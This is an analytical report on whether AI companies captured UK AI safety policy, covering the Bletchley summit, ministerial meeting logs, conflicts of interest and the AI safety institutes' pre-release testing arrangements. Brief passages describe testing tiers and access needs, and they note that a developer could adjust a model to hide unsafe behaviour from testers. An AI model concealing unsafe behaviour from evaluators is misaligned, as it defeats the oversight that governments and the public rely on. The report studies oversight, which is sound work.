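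### The origin of the "frontier AI" scope

On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit, which centred on "frontier AI". Sunak had already called the three companies "frontier labs" in June. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier AI for regulatory purposes as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

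Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation known as GovAI. Eight of the paper's 24 authors had company affiliations:

- Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind;
- Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield at OpenAI, although Hadfield was also a professor at the University of Toronto;
- Eric Horvitz at Microsoft;
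- Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere.

Authorship did not always mean writing, since it could also reflect detailed comments or attendance at a workshop.

On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its announcement defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The British government's summit definition covered general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced ones. Both dropped the condition in Anderljung and colleagues' paper that a model could be dangerous.

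The shared wording is good evidence that companies influenced how the government described its subject, but weaker evidence that they chose the subject, because academics, non-profit researchers and security officials were raising the same risks. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation would not be enough, and proposed that developers register with regulators and report to them, with licensing as a possible further step. The government adopted the focus on frontier models for its summit but imposed none of these duties. If company influence distorted the result, the harm more likely lies in the absence of these duties than in the word "frontier".

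### The organisers' case for a narrow summit

Sunak's representative for the summit was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and start-up investor. The plan was for about 100 delegates, with company places limited to the developers of the most powerful models. Tech Monitor reported Clifford's explanation that the summit needed these firms because it was about the risks of the models they were building for the following year. Clifford denied that this would let large companies "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller ones. He wrote that companies whose systems might be dangerous should face greater scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

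The government had some reason to invite AI developers. Only they could show officials an unreleased model or change how it was trained, and an invitation gave the government a chance to ask for something in return. Before the summit, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their own safety policies in response to an official overview of good practice, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament. Outsiders could then compare what the companies had promised with what they did.

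Critics had two complaints. Ekaterina Almasque, an investor at OpenOcean, wanted start-ups at the summit as well. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the government had narrowed the remit to frontier AI. Clifford's argument addresses Almasque's complaint but not Birtwistle's, because it takes the narrow remit as given. If the summit had dealt with discrimination by systems already in use, the people with the most relevant knowledge would have included those systems' users and the people subject to them.

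The UK government held or supported 24 events before the summit with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's summary of participants' views, records broad agreement that frontier risks mattered, but participants also raised bias, job losses, online fraud and monopoly power. One suggestion was that complex rules could favour large foreign firms and make Britain a place of regulatory capture. The government published the summary on 31 October, a day before the summit opened. It replied that the summit would still focus mainly on frontier risks, and that the planned AI Safety Institute would also examine social harms.

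A week before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted complaints about its narrow guest list. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, he nevertheless thought the prime minister deserved credit for attempting international leadership.

### Ministers' meeting logs

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes a quarterly list of its ministers' meetings. From April to June 2023, the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, and Chloe Smith, who covered for her from May, held eight one-to-one meetings about AI with companies or their leaders (DSIT, 2023). They met Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Faculty, Bosch, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First, once each. They also met academics such as Hinton, but had no one-to-one meeting about AI with a consumer group, trade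 union or campaign. Camrose, the junior minister, met several such groups together at a roundtable in June.

The pattern continued over the summer, when Donelan met Google DeepMind on 24 August and Anthropic on 29 August, according to DSIT. On 29 August she also held one roundtable for eight other bodies, including the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute and GovAI. None of DSIT's entries for July to September lists the summit as the purpose.

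The summit first appears as a stated purpose on 9 October, when Donelan met Google DeepMind and OpenAI separately. The table counts every entry in DSIT (2024) for a meeting before 1 November if the purpose column names the AI Safety Summit. Each entry counts once, however many people attended.

| Type of body | Entries | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Single company | 24 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral, xAI, Palantir, Sony and 17 others |
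| Civil society group or individual | 4 | Which?, Connected by Data, UKBlackTech and the researcher Natalie Byrom |
| Roundtable | 3 | One through techUK, mainly for companies; one each at the British Academy and with the Royal Society, mainly for academics and non-profit groups |
| University | 1 | Imperial College London |
| Other | 2 | AI Fringe, a series of public events; the chairs of the summit's roundtables |

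Companies had 24 of the 34 entries. Civil society groups had four, or three if UKBlackTech, which promotes diversity in the technology industry, counts as an industry body. The timing was also unequal, with one civil society meeting on 26 October and the other three on 30 October, two days before the summit.

The rule leaves out some large meetings. On 17 October Donelan joined a roundtable with more than 100 organisations, nearly all of them businesses, but its stated purpose was "frontier AI safety". On 25 October she held another for think tanks. Counting entries also understates civil society's contact with ministers in one respect, because Camrose's British Academy roundtable included nearly 30 bodies, among them Citizens Advice and the Ada Lovelace Institute. But a group that shares a meeting with 28 others has far less time to make its case than a company meeting a minister alone.

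Few of these companies could have gained from a scheme to protect the largest developers. Perhaps eight of the 24 built large general-purpose models. The rest included Bosch, the drug-discovery firm LabGenius and the defence company Helsing. Many of the October meetings look like a consolation for firms that would not be at Bletchley. They also took place after the government had settled the summit's scope. The one-to-one meetings in April and May are more important evidence because the agenda was still forming, and early access had also mattered most in the Basel negotiations.

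These records have serious gaps. Some entries give a purpose but no organisation, including the one for Camrose's meeting on 27 September "to discuss AI". Descriptions are rarely longer than a few words. Donelan's entry for Jade Leung on 28 September gives the purpose as "Meeting on AI", which could describe a policy discussion or a job interview. Leung later became chief technology officer of the government's AI institute.

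The logs also cover only ministers, so they omit meetings held by Clifford or the taskforce. The department's log omits the Downing Street meeting in May, although Smith attended, because the Cabinet Office publishes the prime minister's meetings separately. The logs show that companies had easier access to ministers, but not what any company asked for.

### Hogarth's and Clifford's investments

Hogarth co-founded Plural, a venture capital fund, and had personally invested in several AI companies before taking the unpaid post. Unusually for an investor, he had argued in the Financial Times in April 2023 that governments should slow the race to build more powerful AI. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised "a series of mitigations", including the sale of some holdings, but did not name the companies.

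DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* identifies four of Hogarth's investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, which the department did not consider within scope. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value at the time of sale. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them.

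Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest and not to pass on confidential information. He continued to work at Plural but stepped back from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

Fixing the price in June was a strong safeguard because no taskforce decision could raise the price of what Hogarth sold. But it could not prevent cultural capture through friendships or a shared outlook. The arrangement also allowed him to keep passive minority interests in collective funds. The declaration does not give the size of the stakes or the dates of sale.

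A Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and the department's top official in private. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reported "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. The committee was less satisfied with the secrecy, and asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment. The department had set no deadline for confirming that the sales were complete. The committee also called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses, so at least one prominent investor was lobbying against the safety agenda. Computer Weekly reported that after the government replied, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained that the government was still doing too little to guard against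 capture.

Much less is on record about Clifford, who represented Sunak from 1 August to 2 November 2023. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists dozens of shareholdings, including LabGenius and Helsing, both of which Camrose met in October to discuss the summit. It also lists an investment in the fund of Plural, the taskforce chair's firm. A member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at GovAI and was seconded to DSIT.

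Those details come from the version dated February 2025, which does not date the investments or the secondment, so it is unclear which of these interests Clifford had during the preparations for the summit. The document includes conditions for his later post as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, such as a ban on new AI investments and a duty to try to sell his shares in Faculty. It includes none for the summit role, though the government may still have set some in 2023. The public could not have checked at the time, because the department released his declaration only on 10 October 2024, in response to a freedom of information request, according to DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024).

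Neither man's record shows a decision that favoured a company he had invested in. The difference between them matters because Clifford, who publicly supported the restricted guest list, had no published declaration at the time of the Bletchley summit.

### Philanthropic money and policy staff

In the autumn of 2023 the argument about influence widened to include charitable donors. The news site Politico reported in September that people worried about extreme risks from AI were shaping Sunak's plans. In October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) investigated the role of Open Philanthropy in American policy. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to direct charity and gives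 high priority to threats to human survival.

Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded several think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security, where Anderljung held a second post.

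The donors had financial and personal ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. One Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and another was married to Anthropic's president.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought it was a conflict of interest for a funder with policy aims to pay the staff who write laws.

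Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that its funders or grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He said the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not select applicants for their views on long-term risk, and that other non-profit groups funded congressional fellows in the same way. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while adding that it valued ideological diversity.

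Levine and Raji also disagreed about who would benefit from licensing. Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Raji thought the cost would keep competitors out. Both could be right at different stages of a company's growth. A start-up well below the threshold for a licence would pay nothing, but the cost could stop it from growing large enough to challenge OpenAI. Even at Anthropic, which had close ties to the donors, not everyone favoured licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June that licensing looked like "picking winners".

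Bordelon's investigation showed that the network had access and that its backers had ties to the companies, but not that a fellow had changed a bill to help a company. Donors who want stricter rules because they fear catastrophe also have different motives from firms seeking profit. The dispute has continued. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that effective altruism receives outsized resources because it fits Silicon Valley's ambitions. Congress has not passed the licensing law that Raji feared.

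## The Bletchley summit, November 2023

Ministers from 28 countries met company executives, academics and campaigners at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Hosts of the summit series have typically decided who takes part, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), so the British government largely chose the guest list.

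### The guest list

The UK government listed 120 organisations: 40 industry and related bodies, 46 from academia and civil society, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral bodies, such as the United Nations. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article on the technology news site UKTN, reported that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. It also counted 34 technology companies in the group, 18 of them large established firms and 16 start-ups or growing companies.

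The American share mostly reflects where the industry was. Matt Clifford told MPs a week later that the few companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

The list's categories do not reliably show who had ties to industry. Cohere For AI appears under academia and civil society, although its parent company, Cohere, appears under industry. The Partnership on AI is in the same group, but Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. The group also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder that Clifford chaired, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an intergovernmental body.

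Some organisations in the industry group had little to sell. Apollo Research tests models for dangerous behaviour, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group manages the investments and charities of eBay's founder.

Moving these seven bodies to more suitable categories would hardly change the totals, leaving 39 in industry and 45 in academia and civil society. But the civil society total is a weak measure of who spoke for the public, because 17 of the 46 bodies are universities or parts of universities, and the list includes no trade union or consumer organisation.

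### Who was in which session

On the first day, participants divided into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. The summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) name the chairs but not the other participants.

| Roundtable | Chair | One of its published conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Governments must act alongside companies' own safeguards |
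| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Potential benefits do not justify rushing safety tests |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, may be suitable |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Governments should clarify how existing privacy and liability rules apply |
| Duties of developers | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary | Companies must improve their safety policies within months |
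| National policy | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can encourage innovation |
| International policy | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate research and model tests |
| Science | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Vendors should bear the burden of proving safety |

No chair worked for an AI company, and several of these conclusions called for companies to do more than they had promised. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government researchers opened each roundtable by presenting their own early work, so companies were not the only source of technical information.

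Attendance was more restricted on the second day, when Sunak met what the UK government's programme called a "small group of governments, companies and experts". According to Clifford, the government invited nine developers, including the seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All but Mistral were American or had American owners. Ten countries and the European Union also took part.

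China did not join this session. Clifford said this was because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and because the talks concerned testing among countries that already cooperated on security. At the same time, Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, without the companies.

### Objections from civil society

Two days before the summit, the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group released an open letter to Sunak from more than 100 organisations. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called it a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".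 They wanted governments to address existing harms, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions and discredited predictive policing. The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

The government replied that it had consulted widely. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology minister Paul Scully said an "inclusive public dialogue" before the summit had let a range of voices shape key decisions. But civil society groups had far fewer logged meetings with ministers about the summit than companies did. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs that the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extreme risks was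 "massively oversold".

The guest list supports Mian on this point. It included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on present harms, as well as the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction risk. Clifford also denied that the summit had ignored social harms. One of the government's presentations showed a model giving less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. But neither point addresses the unions' complaint that the people affected by such systems had no seats of their own.

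Some summit participants were also dissatisfied. Seven organisations and five individual experts signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) on the first day. Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on society, was one of them. The signatories called for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", including independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They also wanted research that informed policy to have "unambiguous independence from industry influence", and regulators and researchers to set the terms of access to AI systems.

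Ministers used the same phrase about homework to justify public testing, but did not accept that new laws were needed. Sunak said on 26 October that Britain would not rush to regulate because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, Computer Weekly reported. Mian told MPs that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, but would keep the question under review. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing, and asked to see the government's assessment.

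The communiqué's signatories cited a decade of evidence of harm from existing systems. Sunak's argument therefore applies better to frontier models than to the systems that most concerned the campaigners, such as software that sets workers' pay.

### The charge of capture

Others went further and warned of capture. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Schaake said policymaking should be independent and "not an opportunity for capture by companies". The article noted that the summit's term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the companies' Frontier Model Forum. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said companies' eagerness to accept a risk-based approach had "set off red flags". Chinasa Okolo, who attended for the Brookings Institution, noted that the main discussions left out harm to the workers who label data for AI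 systems.

In AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, Amba Kak, who led the institute, alleged a "complete industry capture of this conversation". Kak expected this to lead to regulation that further entrenched the industry's interests.

Clifford rejected the charge before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He argued that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". He said that seven very large corporations had to submit models for testing and that small firms did not.

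This is a reasonable reply to the fear of entry-barrier capture, but not of corrosive capture, in which industry weakens the rules. The large companies faced more scrutiny than small ones only because they had agreed to it.

Mitchell's evidence is also weak on its own. A company may accept a measure because it costs little, because it shares the concern, or because refusing would look bad. The companies also wanted different things. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Meta's representatives, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, took a relatively benign view of the dangers, while other participants feared human extinction. Martin thought capture by the technology giants was a real danger, but that the government had handled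 it "reasonably well", given that it needed the companies' cooperation to make any progress.

### The declaration and the companies' policies

The summit's outputs allow a closer test because they can be compared with what companies wanted and with the alternatives. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Companies did not sign the declaration, and Clifford confirmed that it created no formal obligations even for the countries.

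The declaration's definition of frontier AI again echoed the Frontier Model Forum's, but governments widened it to cover some narrow systems that could cause harm. They also named bias, privacy and fairness among the issues to address, and agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Companies would welcome that phrase, but the British government had been promoting a "pro-innovation" approach since its March white paper.

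Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, responded to the declaration by calling for binding requirements on developers of powerful AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The declaration included none, but the need for countries to agree could be enough to explain that. Clifford said the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to bring in China as well as the United States. He declined to describe the negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies influenced the wording.

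Company influence is easier to trace in the safety policies that seven developers published before the summit. Donelan had asked for them in September, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, listed in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company states in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it slow or pause development.

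The government acknowledged that several companies were already doing this. Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's existing version in his summit speech, published as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, and the roundtable on developers' duties was about the practice. This is close to what Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, with companies offering their own policies as a template for government. The government also made clear that its recommendations were not mandatory policy.

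*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the companies' published policies and rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, DeepMind's much worse and Meta's worse still. It also proposed stricter measures, including compulsory risk assessments and limits on computing power. The developers' roundtable itself concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate".

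### Testing before release

Sunak presented the agreement on testing as a turning point. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that only the companies had tested new models for safety until then, and that governments would now work with them on testing before release. He welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

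In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place. The statement does not mention access to models or what would happen if a model failed a test. The UK government's summary of the summit includes a firmer promise, that companies would support independent testing of their next models.

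Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access but conceded that "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Britain had not asked for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Clifford argued that testers needed a model only in the form the public would receive, such as a chatbot.

Three of the companies had already promised access in June, so the agreement largely extended that arrangement. But it did not obviously benefit them. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and Clifford expected commercial pressure to make such delays harder to accept. The safety institutes' later experience is better evidence of how useful the promise was.

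A binding alternative was available that same week. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring American developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order did not require licences, but it made disclosure a legal duty instead of leaving it to the companies' goodwill.

### The science report

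The summit output that most closely matched a company proposal was the "State of the Science" report. On 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) presented the panel as a practical outcome for the summit and warned against "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood the technology. Sunak proposed an expert panel a week later, also citing the IPCC.

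A fuller version appeared the next day in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Amodei also co-wrote it, and Cuéllar later chaired the summit's roundtable on international policy. The table compares the proposal with the terms governments agreed, which the UK government set out in *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

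| Feature | Proposal by Suleyman and colleagues | Report agreed at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety and security, leaving other issues to other bodies | Capabilities and risks of frontier AI |
| Policy role | No regulatory or policymaking authority | No policy or regulatory recommendations |
| Form | A permanent organisation making regular assessments | One report before the next summit |
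| Experts | From companies, universities, governments and civil society | Academics, advised by a panel of countries' representatives |
| Evidence | Companies share detailed information, with their intellectual property protected | Existing research |

The timing and the shared limits suggest that the companies had influence, but Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also called for a similar panel in September, and ministers agreed to the report in the session that companies did not attend. The result was more independent of industry than the proposal. Yoshua Bengio, an academic and a pioneer of modern AI, agreed to chair it, and Clifford said the government had asked countries not to nominate people with "big commercial interests".

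Companies did help review later editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, under civil society.

The report did not require companies to do anything, not even supply data. The communiqué's signatories had asked for research with a mandate to obtain that data. Still, the report gave governments that lacked technical staff a shared account of the evidence from academics, so it probably served the public even though company leaders had asked for something like it.

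### Proposals left for later summits

Participants had raised stronger measures. The UK government's summary records several suggestions that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Others proposed requiring some models to be proven safe before release, or having governments test models during training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. The summary does not identify who proposed them or who, if anyone, objected.

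That delay could be corrosive capture if companies had secured it, but the evidence is stronger that the government itself was reluctant to legislate. It had published its light-touch white paper before Sunak met company leaders at Downing Street. Clark's committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the government left it out of the legislative programme announced on 7 November. Company leaders then gave ministers further reasons to wait, though ministers might well have waited anyway.

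The summit therefore provides evidence that companies influenced the science report, though any resulting harm is hard to see. There is also evidence that postponing binding rules may have done harm, but it is hard to prove that companies influenced that decision. Minutes of the closed sessions, or records of what companies said about legal duties, could help to settle whether they did. The British government could not guarantee that later summits would take up the postponed proposals. When an MP asked whether later summits would keep their focus on safety, Clifford answered that it would be "for the hosts".

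## Government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

At Bletchley the companies agreed to support government testing of their next models, and Britain and the United States each set up a public body to do the testing. Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired into Britain's AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration placed the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Neither institute could order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

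### Staff and money

Both institutes hired people who had worked for the companies whose models they would test. The AI Security Institute lists its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as a former leader of OpenAI's governance team. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, had run a research team at OpenAI.

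Without the hires, the British department would have stayed as Hogarth found it in 2023, with one person who had a machine-learning background. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) explains that leaving the tests to the developers would have meant relying on firms with commercial reasons to proceed whatever the results. The hires also helped to win the companies' trust, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank.

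That trust could also make testers reluctant to criticise former colleagues. In the Basel negotiations, large banks' views were most strongly linked to the positions of regulators who had worked at such banks. The institutes have published too few decisions for a similar study. Irving attributed the pressure to the law rather than to anyone's background. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid when companies took part voluntarily.

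Taxpayers fund the institutes' testing. Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, and in early 2025 TIME put its budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. Companies have contributed to a separate fund, the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 to pay outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, and OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in February 2026. That pledge is less than a tenth of the institute's yearly budget and does not pay for tests of OpenAI's models. The institute depends much more on access to the models than on the pledge.

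### The American consortium

In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 members to support the American institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia joined, along with universities, non-profit groups, banks and state agencies. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory accept staff, equipment or money from outside partners but not pay them. Five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and safety and security.

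Companies could therefore influence the methods that testers might later use on the companies' products. But NIST decided what to publish, its guidelines were voluntary, and members had no vote, as companies do at 3GPP. A firm with staff for all five groups still had an advantage over a charity that could spare only one person. The membership list shows who had access but not who proposed which passage, so it isn't enough to determine whether companies changed NIST's guidance.

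### Disputes and agreements over access

When Sunak announced the companies' promise of "early or priority access" in June 2023, his officials had not yet worked out what it meant. TIME reports that the government then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and because giving them to one government would invite demands from others. Officials dropped the request after deciding they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately called the request a mistake.

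Matt Clifford's statement to MPs that Britain had not asked for model weights fits this account only if he meant the final arrangement and not the earlier negotiations. Officials believed that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing for the weights. This is the clearest case of the institute's dependence on the companies affecting its conduct, although the public probably lost little at first, because the institute lacked the staff to examine weights. By January 2025 Irving was saying that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, and that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

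The other early dispute was about secrecy. If the institute tested a model on a company's computers, employees could watch, learn the questions and adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour. KPMG had gained a similar advantage by obtaining the American audit regulator's inspection lists. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that can give expert help with that can probably help with a dangerous one.

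Access still came slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing. By November, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to American reviews. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and reached an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026.

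The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding, and they cover much more than testing. Anthropic's memorandum covers the use of its models in public services, and OpenAI's covers possible investment in data centres. A government that hopes for a company's investment has another reason not to antagonise that company.

The most important terms of access are largely unknown. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model, set a minimum testing period or give the government a right to publish. The British institute chooses its priorities, but a company decides whether to offer a particular model. TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often would not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them.

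### A test before release, step by step

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute works. The table follows that account and adds the points at which a company can refuse, delay or limit a test.

| Stage | What the institute does | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Looks for systems likely to match or beat the best available, using computing power as a rough guide | Whether to offer the model, and how early to mention it |
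| Preparation | Writes the tests, scoring rules and a draft report before the model arrives | What it tells testers about the model and its own test results |
| Access | Asks for the release version, a version without safety training, and the means to switch off safeguards and retrain the model | Which versions and tools it supplies |
| First tier | Runs automated tests within days, and reports within one to two weeks | The launch date, which limits the time for testing |
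| Second tier | Adds tailored tests and some expert attacks over one to two weeks | Whether to allow more time |
| Third tier | Adds full expert attacks, and sometimes trials of people working with and without the model, over several weeks | Whether to postpone the launch |
| Report | Sends its findings to the company before launch | Whether to fix the problems, and whether to release the model anyway |
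| Publication | Decides what to publish | Which details it treats as commercially confidential |

Time severely limits testing. If a company hands over a model three weeks before launch, the first tier, with its checks and report, may take two weeks. If the results are alarming, the institute has one week for a second tier that can take two, and none for the third. To gain time, the institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but then it must judge how closely the proxy resembles the product.

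Access to the model without safety training matters just as much. If the institute receives only the release version and that version refuses to help with a weapon, the testers learn that its safeguards withstood their attempts, but not whether the model has dangerous knowledge that a more determined attacker might extract.

Companies have both commercial and security reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, leaked credentials and tampering among the risks of letting outsiders in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert work with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. The risks are real, but when a company refuses access "for security", outsiders cannot check whether that is the true reason. The British government's institute tries to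 give companies less reason to refuse by restricting each project to a named list of staff and using code names for companies and tests.

### New names and narrower remits in 2025

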